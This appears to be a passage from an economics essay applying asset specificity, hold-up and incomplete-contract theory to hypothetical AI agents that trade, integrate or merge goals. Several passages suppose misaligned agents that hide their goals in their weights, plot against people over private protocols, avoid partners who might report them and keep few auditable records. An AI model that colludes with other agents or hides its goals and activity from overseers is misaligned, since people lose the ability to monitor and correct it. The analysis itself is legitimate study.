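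Masten (1984) studied nearly 2,000 inputs for one large aerospace project, again counting an input as specific if the contractor was its only user, and used a survey of the procurement team to identify which inputs were complex. The contractor made in-house over 90 percent of the inputs that were both specific and complex, and under 1 percent of those that were neither.

Joskow (1987) compared coal-burning power companies in different parts of the United States. Those in the East could choose among several coal suppliers, while those in the West had fewer options and so had more to fear from a supplier that demanded better terms. The eastern companies signed relatively short contracts, whereas western contracts could run for fifteen years or more. This supports the theory's account of the danger of depending on a few suppliers, but not the idea that this danger has to end in a merger, because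 few of the power companies owned the mines that supplied them.

Comparisons between industries support the same conclusion. Aluminium refineries are expensive, and they sit close to the mines because the ore costs a lot to transport. One company often owns both mine and refinery. This is far less often the case for tin, whose ore is cheaper to transport and whose refineries are less specialised. Grain travels in general-purpose ships hired for single voyages, while iron ore needs specialised ships, which steelmakers own or book for long periods.

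In a broader survey, *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, Lafontaine and Slade (2007) collect results for each kind of specificity. A positive result means more specificity went with more integration.

| Kind of specificity | Results | Positive | Positive and statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Human | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Dedicated | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Site | 3 | 2 | 1 |
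| Timing | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Of these 22 results, 20 are positive, and only one of the two negative ones is statistically significant. That one concerns shoe manufacturers' links with retailers, while most of the other studies are about manufacturers and their suppliers. The survey also found that firms tend to integrate more when inputs are complex or conditions are uncertain. Lafontaine and Slade called the weight of the evidence overwhelming, but the 22 results are not independent, because some studies produced more than one of them.

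### Why the record is weaker than it looks

Researchers cannot observe specificity directly, so they use stand-ins, some of them poor. Technical complexity is one example, since computers are complex but most firms readily buy them from outside. In Monteverde and Teece's study, the engineering estimate could equally measure specialised skill or complexity, and Lafontaine and Slade count it as evidence for both.

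Having only one buyer is also an unreliable sign of specificity, because it may result from the decision it is supposed to explain. A car maker that has decided to make its own door handles has little reason to stick to a standard design, so it will end up as the only user of its handles. Bresnahan and Levin add that market conditions affect the number of buyers. If a factory is efficient only at large scale, several companies may settle for the same part. History also matters, since Japanese and American car makers faced similar engineering problems but organised their suppliers very differently.

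Few studies measure how much money companies save by choosing between ownership and contracts. Power plants next to coal mines are a textbook case of specificity, but there is little evidence that plants that own their mine do better than those with long contracts. The comparison is difficult because companies choose the arrangement they expect to suit them. Forbes and Lederman came closer by studying US airlines. They found that airlines were more likely to own their regional carriers on routes with bad weather, where schedules often have to change at short notice. Carriers owned by the airline also had fewer delays than independent ones, especially in bad weather.

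Another difficulty is that firms often own plants along a supply chain without moving goods between them. Using data on shipments from American plants, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014) found that roughly half of the plants that could supply another plant of the same firm shipped nothing to it. They suggested that firms own these plants mainly to share intangible inputs such as management know-how. So although specificity is a fairly good guide to which inputs a firm will make for itself, it leaves much of what firms own unexplained.

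### Sorting the assets of AI agents

The same measure can be applied to AI agents by asking what each asset would be worth with a different partner. The answers below are estimates based on how the assets work, because nobody has yet run tests like Masten's on AI agents.

| Asset | Value with another partner | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Money | All of it | None |
| Standard chips with a power supply | Nearly all | Low |
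| General skills, such as programming | Nearly all | Low |
| Accumulated context about a partner's work | Little, unless the new partner works similarly | Medium to high |
| Shared memory | What each agent can extract and still interpret | Medium to high |
| A private protocol | Nothing until someone else adopts it | High |
| Components trained together | Little without the other half | High |
| Hardware designed for one agent's software | What other software can make of it | High |

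General-purpose compute is like the ships that carry grain, because another customer can use it if the first one leaves. It can still be specific in other ways. A data centre that B builds beside A's power station is specific to its site, and a large expansion that only A has a use for is a dedicated asset. Timing also makes compute specific if A has to finish a training run by a certain date and cannot find thousands of spare chips elsewhere that week.

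The high-specificity assets at the bottom of the table all involve two agents that have adapted to each other. Suppose A and B train two neural networks together, so that A's network passes its internal signals straight to B's instead of writing text. The pair may work faster than two agents exchanging messages, but a third agent, C, couldn't interpret the signals, and A would have to train again to work with C.

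Shared standards reduce this dependence. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue that standard protocols let each AI agent connect once to a common system instead of separately to every partner. Twenty agents need 190 links to connect in pairs, but only twenty through a common protocol. Language models can also translate between data formats that previously needed hand-written code to connect. Klein and Wieczorek conclude that companies will break up into many small specialised suppliers in fields where knowledge changes quickly. They founded a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents, so they have a stake in this prediction.

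Even so, Klein and Wieczorek expect some dependence to remain. A company's main records, with their history and special rules, are costly to move, and they treat these records as a specific investment that favours integration. They also warn that the owner of a common protocol could turn it into a proprietary gateway. Every agent that had built its business around the protocol would then depend on the owner. A standard may make it cheap to connect to new partners, but changing partners will still be expensive if each new combination of agents needs its own tests.

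### Does copying make skills less specific?

A human bookkeeper may take months to learn a client's habits, and that knowledge leaves with the bookkeeper. An AI agent can save what it has learned and load it into a thousand copies. If B learns how A's data centre works and gives A a copy of that knowledge, B can no longer disrupt A's work by leaving. A replacement for B might also learn fast enough to catch up in a few hours. On this view, human specificity, which has some of the strongest support in studies of firms, would almost disappear among AI agents.

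Copying might also remove the motive that Atalay and colleagues proposed for common ownership, which is to spread know-how. Agents that can sell each other know-how as a file would have less need to merge in order to share it.

On the other hand, copying a skill doesn't make it useful to anyone else. If B knows how A's undocumented software works, a thousand copies of that knowledge are worth no more to C than one. B may also refuse to hand over a copy, because its skills may be hard to separate from the rest of its weights, which A could use to replace B or to search it for weaknesses. A misaligned agent has particular reason to refuse, since its weights might reveal goals it wants to hide.

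Both arguments are right, but about different quantities. Specificity, k, is a fraction, while the loss a partner can threaten also depends on how much money or effort was invested. Suppose B spends 40 on learning A's systems, and the knowledge is worthless elsewhere. Then k = 1 and B has 40 at stake. If B can learn the same things for 2, k is still 1 but B has only 2 at stake, which is hardly worth a dispute. This fits Ellingsen and Miettinen's result that low unrecoverable costs are enough to keep trade on the open market.

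Easy learning and copying therefore remove most of the dependence that comes from ordinary know-how. They help much less with jointly trained components if the training used a lot of compute. A and B could each keep a working pair by copying both halves, but each would then own part of the other. Copying also doesn't reduce dependence on a physical asset such as a chip plant.

### What A and B would do

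If B sells A standard chips that many others would buy, and A could get similar ones elsewhere, neither would lose much by ending the relationship. The theory predicts they would trade at arm's length. The same goes for renting out computing power or doing programming work for each other.

Suppose instead that B designs a chip around A's software and builds a production line for it. The line is worth 100 while A buys the chips and 20 otherwise, so k = 0.8. With the earlier cost figures, plain trade would cost the two agents 26 a year, a hybrid 17 and common control 14, so they would have a reason to put the plant and the data centre under one decision-maker.

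A and B could also avoid the problem by keeping to standard chips. At k = 0.1, trade costs 5 a year, so switching to the custom design would raise their costs by 9. They will keep the standard chips and remain separate if the custom ones are worth an extra 8 a year, but will build the custom ones and integrate if they are worth an extra 12.

Hybrids may be unavailable to misaligned agents, because most safeguards in human hybrids depend on courts or arbitrators. If doing without these adds 6 a year to the cost of a hybrid, it is never the cheapest arrangement, and A and B would switch directly from trade to common control at k = 0.32. Agents with k between 0.2 and 0.32 would keep trading without safeguards, and those with k between 0.32 and 0.5 would integrate instead of signing a long contract.

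Secrecy would also tie such agents together. A and B could not easily plot against people over a standard protocol that people can read, so they would need a private one, which is highly specific to the two of them. They would also have few other partners to choose from, because any new agent they approached might report them. Like a power company in the American West, A might depend on B before either had built anything specialized. Agents that only trade openly, within their developers' rules, would have more possible partners and so less reason to integrate.

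These figures are for common control, in which B keeps its own goals. On Wei Dai's account, merging goals leaves no separate agent who could cheat the other, so specificity would hardly affect the cost of a merger. Suppose that building and checking a successor with the merged goals costs the equivalent of 12 a year, whatever the assets are. At k = 0.8, common control costs 14, so A and B would merge their goals. If the successor cost 16, B would work under A instead. High specificity therefore gives agents a reason to leave the open market, but the kind of integration they choose depends on how much a trustworthy successor costs.

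The cost of merging also affects which assets the agents build. If a merger costs 12 a year, custom chips cost only 7 more than trading in standard ones, so custom chips worth an extra 8 become worth making. Agents that can merge cheaply would therefore tend to design hardware and software that work only with each other's. An observer who later found such specific assets inside a merged AI could not tell whether the assets had caused the merger or the agents had built them because they expected to merge.

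## Hold-up: bargaining after the investment is made

Once B has paid for a production line for A's custom chips, A can hold B up by demanding a discount. B can hold A up by demanding a higher price if A has redesigned its data centre around chips that only B makes.

### What a partner can take

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses the example of a printing press to calculate how much is at risk. The press costs its owner $4,000 a day in fixed costs and $1,500 a day to run. A publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is installed, the fixed costs no longer affect whether the owner keeps it there. Moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day, so the owner needs only $2,500 a day to cover the running costs and match that $1,000. The remaining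 $3,000 is the quasi-rent, which is the amount an asset earns above the minimum needed to keep it in its present use after the investment is made. The owner needs this money to recover the price of the press, so it isn't spare profit.

A second publisher would pay $3,500 a day for the press where it stands, so the first publisher can push the price down only to about that level and capture $2,000 of the $3,000. Without the second publisher, the whole $3,000 would be at risk.

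The owner of the press can also threaten the publisher. A newspaper has to come out every morning, so the owner can allege a breakdown and ask for more money. The publisher would struggle to disprove this, and a court victory a year later would come too late to get the paper printed. Klein and colleagues pointed out that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and use a printer anywhere in the country, generally do not. They concluded that companies are more likely to merge as the sum a partner can capture grows. This conclusion depends on their explicit assumption that a larger sum at stake raises the cost of contracts more than the cost of ownership.

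### How much value hold-up destroys

A discount only moves money from B to A. The two agents lose value jointly because B sees the discount coming and invests less.

Suppose B chooses an amount of investment, i, which costs it i²/2. The investment adds value i if B deals with A, but only λi if B deals with anyone else, where λ lies between 0 and 1. (In terms of specificity, λ = 1 − k.) After investing, B bargains with A, and they split the gain from dealing equally. B therefore gets what it could earn elsewhere plus half of the difference:

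λi + ½(i − λi) = (1 + λ)i/2.

Each extra unit of investment brings B (1 + λ)/2 and costs it i, so B stops at i = (1 + λ)/2. A single decision-maker that counted the whole value would go on to i = 1. The joint gain that A and B miss is

(1 − i)²/2 = (1 − λ)²/8.

In this example, the stakes are scaled so that full investment costs 500 and adds 1,000. If the investment is worthless elsewhere (λ = 0), B invests half the ideal amount, which costs 125 and adds 500. The joint gain is 375 instead of 500, a loss of 125. If the investment keeps 60 percent of its value elsewhere (λ = 0.6), B invests 80 percent of the ideal amount, which costs 320 and adds 800, and the loss is only 20. A merger of goals that costs 50 would therefore be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. It would break even at a λ of about 0.37.

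B also has a reason to spend money on keeping its options open. Raising λ from 0 to 0.6 would increase B's own gain by 195, from 125 to 320, but the joint gain by only 105. B might therefore pay 150 for a more flexible production line that is worth 105 to the pair. Klein and colleagues expected waste of this kind, such as a publisher paying for a standby press it would not otherwise want.

### If the assumptions fail

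The table shows how the loss of 125 changes when each assumption behind it fails. In every row, the investment is worthless to anyone else.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B cannot fix the price beforehand | A binds itself to pay 750 for the full investment and nothing for less, so B invests fully | 0 |
| B bears the whole cost | A pays half the cost in advance, so B invests fully | 0 |
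| B foresees the hold-up | B invests fully, gets 500 and only breaks even | 0 |
| They split the gain equally | B expects a quarter of the gain and invests a quarter of the ideal amount | 281 |
| Bargaining always succeeds | It breaks down one time in ten, and B invests less because of that | 196 |
| Only B invests | A has a similar investment to make, and each gets half the return on its own | 250 |

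If both agents have to invest, changing the split does not help. If B received the entire gain, it would have no reason to underinvest, but A would then invest nothing, and the loss would rise from 250 to 500.

The model also leaves out future dealings, which may make A reluctant to cheat. It assumes too that a merger ends the bargaining. That is plausible if the agents merge their goals, but if they only come under common control, B can still threaten to work badly or leave.

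### Remedies short of merging

The cheapest remedy is often for the customer to share the cost. B invests fully if its share of the cost matches its share of the return, for example if it pays half and gets half. At λ = 0.6, A needs to pay only 20 percent of the cost. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Coase (2000) recalled learning on a visit to American companies in 1931–32 that customers commonly paid for specialised equipment, even when it stood in the supplier's plant. Cost sharing requires A to know what B spent, because B would gain by overstating it.

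A party can also post a bond that it forfeits if it cheats. The ice-cream chain Tastee-Freeze sold its franchisees most of their equipment but rented them one essential part for a dollar a month. Klein and colleagues argue that this kept up quality, because a franchisee expelled for poor work would lose the part and be left with equipment worth little. The arrangement also let the chain threaten honest franchisees.

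Staging the investment limits what either side can grab at one time. Suppose B agrees to build ten small production lines for A at a price of 80 each. Each line costs B 60 to build and is worth 100 to A. If B builds all ten before A pays, A can push the price down to 50 and save 300. If A pays for each line before B starts the next, paying only 50 for the first saves A 30, but A loses the 180 it would have gained from the other nine. The protection weakens near the end, when A has little left to lose. Staging also does little for a large chip plant that produces nothing until it is complete. A could pay in instalments as B builds the plant, but A would then have money tied up in an unfinished plant that B controls.

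The remaining remedy is a long-term contract that names the supplier and sets a price formula. Courts may be slow to enforce it. Klein and colleagues cite Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, the lawsuits were still going on, and customers that had settled had accepted much less than the contracts promised. A long-term contract can also create the problem it was meant to prevent, and economists' favourite example is a dispute about car bodies.

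### General Motors and Fisher Body

In the 1910s most cars had open bodies. Fisher Body, a Detroit company run by six brothers, was the leading maker of closed bodies, and General Motors wanted a secure supply. In 1919 General Motors bought 60 percent of Fisher Body's shares and agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. It would pay cost plus 17.6 percent, with interest on capital excluded from the cost. A voting trust left the brothers in control for the first five years. In 1926 General Motors bought the remaining 40 percent of the shares.

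Klein and colleagues presented this as a hold-up. The exclusive contract made it safe for Fisher Body to invest in equipment for General Motors' models, but it left General Motors unable to go elsewhere, and demand for closed bodies then grew far faster than anyone had expected. According to their article, Fisher Body charged too much and refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. Benjamin Klein later added that Fisher Body deliberately used too much labour. The formula appeared to reward the excess labour and the distant plants, since an extra $100 spent on wages or freight earned Fisher Body $17.60, while an extra $100 of interest on a new machine earned it nothing. On this account, General Motors found the arrangement intolerable and ended it by merging with Fisher Body.

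The story became the standard example of hold-up, but Coase later found that Fisher Body had built its plants near General Motors' plants in Pontiac, St. Louis, Flint, Lansing and elsewhere. He also thought it absurd that the Fisher brothers would sabotage General Motors while sitting on its board and executive committee. Inefficient methods would also have hurt their sales to other car makers. Coase described another supplier, A. O. Smith, which made car frames hundreds of miles from Detroit with equipment largely specific to General Motors. The two companies did business harmoniously for decades without merging.

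Klein replied in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* (2000) that 12 of the 14 plants Fisher Body had added by 1924 were near General Motors' plants, and accepted that the contract had worked well until then. He now placed the hold-up in 1925–26, when Fisher Body's sales of closed bodies to General Motors roughly tripled. General Motors wanted a large new body plant beside its Buick factory in Flint, but Fisher Body preferred to keep shipping bodies 57 miles from Detroit. General Motors' president, Alfred Sloan, later testified that buying the rest of the company had been "a must". Klein argued that a contract and a good reputation restrain partners only within a "self-enforcing range". If conditions change enough, a partner gains more by exploiting the contract than it loses by forfeiting the other's goodwill.

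Fisher Body also had ordinary reasons to stay in Detroit, where it had its largest plant and served other customers, including Chrysler. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, adds that the brothers' bonuses had depended on General Motors' performance since 1924, so they had little to gain from exploiting the company. Freeland also argues that General Motors could have outvoted the brothers because the voting trust had expired. Klein replies that the law did not let General Motors use its majority against the interests of the other shareholders.

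Klein has since changed the date of the main hold-up to 1922. In this version, Fisher Body agreed to build plants beside General Motors' factories only after General Motors offered to provide half of the new capital, while the price formula stayed the same. That would have raised Fisher Body's return on its own capital. In a hypothetical case where bodies cost $10 million a year to make, the formula gives Fisher Body a margin of $1.76 million. That is a return of 17.6 percent if Fisher Body supplied all $10 million of the capital, but 35.2 percent if General Motors supplied half. Because no plant had to be built in the wrong place, the hold-up in this version transferred money to Fisher Body without wasting much.

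Coase had described the same kind of payment as normal practice and as a way to avoid hold-up. The disagreement is over whether the 17.6 percent already compensated Fisher Body for building such plants. The contract did not specify where plants should go or who should pay for them. Brooks, who had been Coase's research assistant on the case, thinks in *The holdup game* (2020) that it was reasonable for Fisher Body to want more, because small plants far from Detroit would weaken its position with other customers and the contract would end in 1929.

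The critics explain the merger differently. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found that the companies trusted each other and that Fisher Body's production involved no specific assets. They argue that General Motors wanted to coordinate production and inventories, secure its supply of bodies and draw on the brothers' talents. Freeland accepts that specific plants mattered but also stresses the brothers' knowledge, the need to design bodies and chassis together, and General Motors' wish to keep Fisher Body's capacity from competitors.

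Freeland did find a hold-up, but it came eight years after the merger. The brothers had kept the body business separate, and other managers at General Motors knew little about it. In 1934, having lost their fortunes in the Depression, the brothers threatened to leave together. Executives offered them options on 100,000 General Motors shares at $40 each, releasing a third of the options each year to give them a reason to stay. The merger had brought the plants under common control, but the brothers still had their own goals and the knowledge needed to run the plants.

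### What the dispute does to the theory

The case is no longer good evidence that hold-up causes mergers. The wider theory still has support, because Lafontaine and Slade found that firms with more specific investments integrate more in many industries. But the studies behind this finding mostly measure specificity, not hold-up. They would give similar results if firms with specific assets merged to coordinate production, as Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber think General Motors did.

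The dispute also shows how hard hold-up is to identify, since researchers who had letters, minutes and sworn testimony still could not agree whether it happened. Each time the evidence undermined one version, Klein found the hold-up in another year or another part of the bargain, which makes his explanation difficult to refute. The link between specific assets and integration is therefore better supported than the claim that hold-up explains it. If coordination is the reason instead, AI agents that could fully trust each other's promises might still integrate.

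### Would AI agents hold each other up?

Honesty would not be enough to prevent it, since, as Klein stresses, a partner can hold another up without deceiving anyone.

Binding commitments would help more. If A could prove to B that its program will pay the agreed price whatever happens, B would invest fully and the loss would disappear. But A could use the same ability to commit to never accepting less than 90 percent of the gain. At λ = 0, B would then invest only a tenth of the ideal amount, and the loss would be 405. A commitment can also go wrong if conditions change, as General Motors' promise to buy from one supplier may have done.

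AI agents could split some investments into very small stages. For example, B could deliver software in hundreds of parts, and A could test and pay for each one within minutes, so neither would have much at stake at any moment. This would not work for software that is useless until finished.

Deception would weaken most of the remedies. B could invent a breakdown, and A could pretend to have another supplier. Cost sharing fails if B can overstate its costs without A noticing. Misaligned agents that hide their activities from people might also keep few records that a partner could audit.

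Sudden changes in relative power would make hold-up worse. Suppose A may soon receive an upgrade that lets it do most of B's work itself. If B thinks there is an even chance that A will take 90 percent of the gain instead of half, B expects to keep 30 percent on average. At λ = 0 it then invests 0.3, and the loss rises from 125 to 245. An AI agent's bargaining position could change as soon as its partner installed a new model, whereas Fisher Body's changed over several years.

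If B's contribution is a chip design and A can copy the file before paying, B has nothing to withhold and loses all its bargaining power. B will then invest only as much as expected sales to other customers justify. B could protect itself by keeping the design secret and selling finished chips, much as the Fisher brothers guarded their knowledge, but A would then depend on B for every chip.

The table applies the same model to these cases. A merger costing 50 pays wherever the loss is larger than that.

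| Situation | Loss at λ = 0 | Loss at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal bargaining after the investment | 125 | 20 |
| A binding agreement on the price | 0 | 0 |
| An even chance that A will take 90 percent of the gain | 245 | 39 |
| A can copy B's contribution without paying | 500 | 80 |

Easy copying therefore makes a merger worthwhile even when the investment would keep most of its value elsewhere. If the agents can commit reliably, they no longer have this reason to merge, however specific the investment is. Any merger would also have to happen before B invests, because afterwards B has already chosen the smaller production line, and A may prefer to demand a discount rather than give B's goals a share in everything A owns.

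## Incomplete contracts and control over assets

General Motors and Fisher Body agreed on a price formula for car bodies but not on where Fisher Body should build its plants. Economists call such an agreement an incomplete contract because it does not specify what happens in some circumstances that matter. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation.

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), the economist Oliver Hart used the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine to show how gaps in contracts arise. The two companies can fix the price and quantity of coal for many years. They would also like to fix its purity, but coal can contain many impurities, and nobody knows which will matter. Ten years later, high-ash coal turns out to be cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. The contract doesn't cover ash, so the mine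 is allowed to supply high-ash coal. The problem is now easy to describe, and the companies can negotiate a switch to cleaner coal. But the mine can charge a high price for switching, because the plant would otherwise have to bring coal from far away.

Other gaps concern things both sides can see but could not prove in court, such as how much effort a manager puts into finding better methods.

### Ownership as the right to fill the gaps

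When a contract leaves a decision open, someone still has to make it. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, called the power to make such a decision a residual right of control and defined ownership as holding that right. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book that then sells unexpectedly well. If the contract doesn't cover a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print one. *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm* gives a similar example, in which Fisher Body's owners could set the production line's speed and the maintenance schedule wherever the contract left these open.

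Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, defined ownership solely as the right to keep others from using an asset. This definition suits AI agents because they can shut others out of a data centre even without legal title to it.

Hart and Moore used the example of a luxury yacht to show why the right to exclude matters. The yacht's chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that the only customer, a tycoon, will value at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef later needs the consent of both the skipper and the tycoon. The three would split the 240 equally, so the chef would get 80, which is less than the 100 spent, and doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's consent, because other skippers are easy to find. The chef gets 120 and so learns the cuisine.

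The example also suggests that one owner should hold assets that are useless without each other. If the chef owned the galley and the skipper owned the hull, the tycoon would have to share the return on any investment he made with both of them. Similarly, if A held the only copy of a chip design and B held the only plant able to make the chip, a third agent that wanted to build its business around the chip would need permission from both, and would have to share its return with them.

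### What one side gains, the other loses

Williamson stresses that a manager can settle disputes within a firm, whereas two separate companies would have to haggle over them. Grossman and Hart asked why this should help, since a self-interested supplier who becomes an employee is still self-interested. If common control only removed problems, a buyer could take over its supplier, leave prices and pay unchanged, and step in only when doing so raised joint profit, so no firm would ever be too large.

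In the theory of incomplete contracts, an owner cannot promise to use its residual rights only in certain cases, because these are the powers that nobody could describe in advance, and no contract can limit their use precisely. Suppose the power plant buys the coal mine. The plant can now order cleaner coal, so it can safely design its boilers for the mine's coal. But a mine manager who thinks of a cheaper way to dig now needs the plant's permission, and the plant can demand much of the gain in return, so the manager has less reason to look for improvements.

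Williamson was mainly concerned with the haggling that follows when a contract fails. Grossman and Hart assumed that this haggling goes smoothly and traced the loss to investments that people never made because they expected to share the return. They also tied control to assets rather than to authority over people. As Hart noted, buying the mine achieves little if only its manager can run it, because the manager can then demand a huge raise for following orders. General Motors had this trouble with the Fisher brothers after it bought their company.

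Grossman and Hart compared their theory with the American insurance industry, where either the insurer or the sales agent may own the list of clients. Whoever owns the list can keep selling to those clients if the two part ways. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 percent of premiums for property and casualty insurance but only about 12 percent for life insurance. The theory predicts this difference. Car insurance comes up for renewal often, and clients stay partly because of the agent's service, so the agent's reward for that effort needs protecting, whereas life insurance clients seldom switch. The two kinds of insurance also differ in other ways, and Grossman and Hart discuss a rival explanation based on who pays for advertising.

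*The Firm as a Subeconomy* objects more generally that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Employees rarely own the assets they work with, so the paper looks for another reason why ownership clusters in firms. The objection has less force for A and B, because they are individual agents and the question is which of them should control which assets.

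### When both agents invest

In the earlier model of hold-up, only B invested. Suppose that A now invests as well, by redesigning its software for B's chips, and on the same terms. Each agent's full investment costs 500 and adds 1,000, and a share λ of the added value survives with another partner. If each agent keeps its own assets, each underinvests as B did before. Counting 1,000 as one unit, the total loss is

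2 × (1 − λ)²/8 = (1 − λ)²/4.

Now put the data centre and the chip plant under B's control. B no longer needs A's consent to use either, so it can collect the whole return on its own investment, and it invests fully. A can do nothing with its investment unless B lets it use the machines. Its outside option is therefore worth nothing, whatever λ was before. A expects half the return, invests half the ideal amount, and the loss is 1/8, or 125. Common control is better than separate ownership if

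1/8 < (1 − λ)²/4,

which means that λ must be below about 0.29. In terms of asset specificity, more than 71 percent of the investments' value has to depend on the partnership.

Merging goals eliminates the loss, because a successor with a single goal counts the whole return on both investments. But the agents must use resources to negotiate and check the merger. The table shows which arrangement loses the least overall for two possible amounts of these resources.

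| λ | Loss if A and B stay separate | Loss if B controls everything | Cheapest if merging goals costs 50 | Cheapest if merging goals costs 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 125 | Merger of goals | Common control |
| 0.2 | 160 | 125 | Merger of goals | Common control |
| 0.4 | 90 | 125 | Merger of goals | Separate ownership |
| 0.6 | 40 | 125 | Separate ownership | Separate ownership |

At a price of 50, merging goals is worthwhile if λ is below about 0.55. Above a price of 125, it is never worthwhile because common control always costs less.

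Common control does better if one agent's investment matters much more than the other's. Suppose A's full investment costs only 50 and adds 100. The loss from discouraging A is then only 12.5, and giving B control is better than separate ownership for λ up to about 0.70. Giving A control would be a mistake, since it would discourage B's investment, which matters more.

Common control does worse if B can't replace A. Suppose λ is 0.2 and B, even with all the assets, could collect only 20 percent of the value of its investment without A's help. B would then underinvest too, and the loss would be 205, compared with 160 under separate ownership. In Grossman and Hart's own model, an owner may also invest too much, a possibility the simpler model here leaves out.

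B would also have to pay for control. At λ = 0, each agent gains 375 if they stay separate. If B controls everything, B gains 750 and A gains 125. A would want at least 250 for its data centre, and B would pay up to 375. A should insist on payment in advance, because it will have little bargaining power once B controls the data centre.

### Could the agents write around the gaps?

The theory assumes that A and B cannot describe future events but can forecast what their investments will earn. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, objected that these assumptions are hard to reconcile. Parties that can forecast their payoffs can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. If the power plant can agree in advance on how to share the cost of any problem, it doesn't need to foresee that the problem will be ash.

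Each side may lie about its costs, but Hart describes a procedure, based on Maskin and Tirole's work, that makes lying unprofitable. Suppose a batch of chips costs B 40 to make, and B reports 60 to get a higher price. A may accept the report or challenge it by naming another figure, such as 40. If A challenges, B pays a large fine to a third party and then chooses whether to supply the batch at 50, halfway between the two figures.

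B's true cost is 40, so it would earn 10 by supplying, and it has already paid the fine. It therefore supplies, which proves that it lied, and the third party gives B's fine to A. If B's cost were 60, it would lose 10 by supplying, so it would refuse, and A would pay a fine too. A therefore challenges only false reports, and B has no reason to make one. The contract then gives B the right incentive to invest, regardless of who owns the plant.

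Maskin and Tirole proved that, under fairly general conditions, gaps in foresight need not matter if the parties can commit not to renegotiate. In the models economists usually study, the result holds even with renegotiation if the parties are at least slightly risk-averse. Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, accepted the insights about ownership that came from incomplete-contract theory but disputed the theory's foundations. Tirole (1999) suggested that economists might be able to explain ownership and authority without assuming that contracts are incomplete.

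Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model in which ownership still matters. According to Hart's lecture, the reply works if both parties are indifferent to risk, no third party can collect fines, and the parties can always renegotiate. Hart was not comfortable with these strong assumptions. He preferred to point out that eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's article, he knew of nobody who had used one of their procedures. He concluded that people are not fully rational.

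In a later model, Hart and Moore assumed that people who feel short-changed do slightly worse work while staying within the contract. Hart and two colleagues tested this on students. Buyers could choose a contract that fixed the price or one that let them set it later within a range. Sellers could punish a buyer at a small cost to themselves, which a purely self-interested seller would never do. Many sellers punished buyers who had set a low price within the range, but they rarely punished buyers under a fixed price, even when it left them with almost no profit. Fixed prices were more profitable for buyers, although they sometimes prevented a worthwhile trade.

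If this is why people need ownership, capable AI agents may need it less. An agent that bears no grudges will not do worse work out of resentment, and it could follow a complicated procedure exactly. But someone must still collect the fines. Both agents must also know B's true cost, and Hart cites work showing that small doubts about what the other side knows can make such procedures fail. Misaligned agents that hide their goals and finances would have many such doubts. Better reasoning would therefore help A and B close some gaps, but probably not those that depend on hidden information.

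Suppose a contract closes only some of the gaps, securing each agent the full return on half of the value it adds and leaving the rest to bargaining. Every loss in the table then falls to a quarter of its original size. At λ = 0, separate ownership loses about 63 and common control about 31. The threshold stays at 0.29, but a merger of goals that costs 50 is no longer worthwhile. Better contracts therefore weaken the case for merging goals before they make ownership irrelevant.

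### Local knowledge and central control

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot who cannot easily pass it on. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether this would still hold if AI could do all the thinking that people do. They adapt Hart and Moore's framework to a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés.

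Their comparison depends on two quantities. The coordination multiplier, m, measures how much more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs all the cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could earn alone. If headquarters owns the cafés, managers share in a larger joint return but lose their fallback. Under the model's rule for dividing profits, the joint return counts with a weight of 1/6 and the fallback with a weight of 1/2. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive if

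m/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or m > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also invests more when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If managers could earn 20 percent of the value on their own, coordination would have to raise the value of their effort by more than 60 percent.

The result reverses if managers hold knowledge they cannot transfer. A café is then worth nothing to headquarters without its manager, and local ownership is always better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this case for local ownership by turning know-how into data that headquarters can copy. AI also lets headquarters handle more information. Suppose a chain has ten cafés and α is 0.2. For central ownership to be better, the multiplier has to exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can keep track of only five cafés, but only about 1.24 if it can keep track of all ten.

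They also cite evidence that control is already becoming more centralised. For example, the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. That fits the theory, but most of the rise came before modern AI, and cheaper transport or larger stores could also have contributed.

The model assumes that managers can work together only through headquarters, and that coordination brings gains only when headquarters owns the assets. A and B have no headquarters and can deal with each other directly. If they could coordinate just as well by agreement, m would be 1 and the condition would fail. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that contracts between machines would still have gaps, partly because machines create more situations for a contract to cover. They therefore expect some AI agents to need control rights of their own.

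Copying could make common control worse. If B controls the servers that hold A's weights, B can copy any skill A learns without paying A for it, so A has no reason to learn one. The loss on A's side then rises from 125 to 500, which is more than is ever lost under separate ownership. B can avoid this only if it can do A's learning itself or change what A wants.

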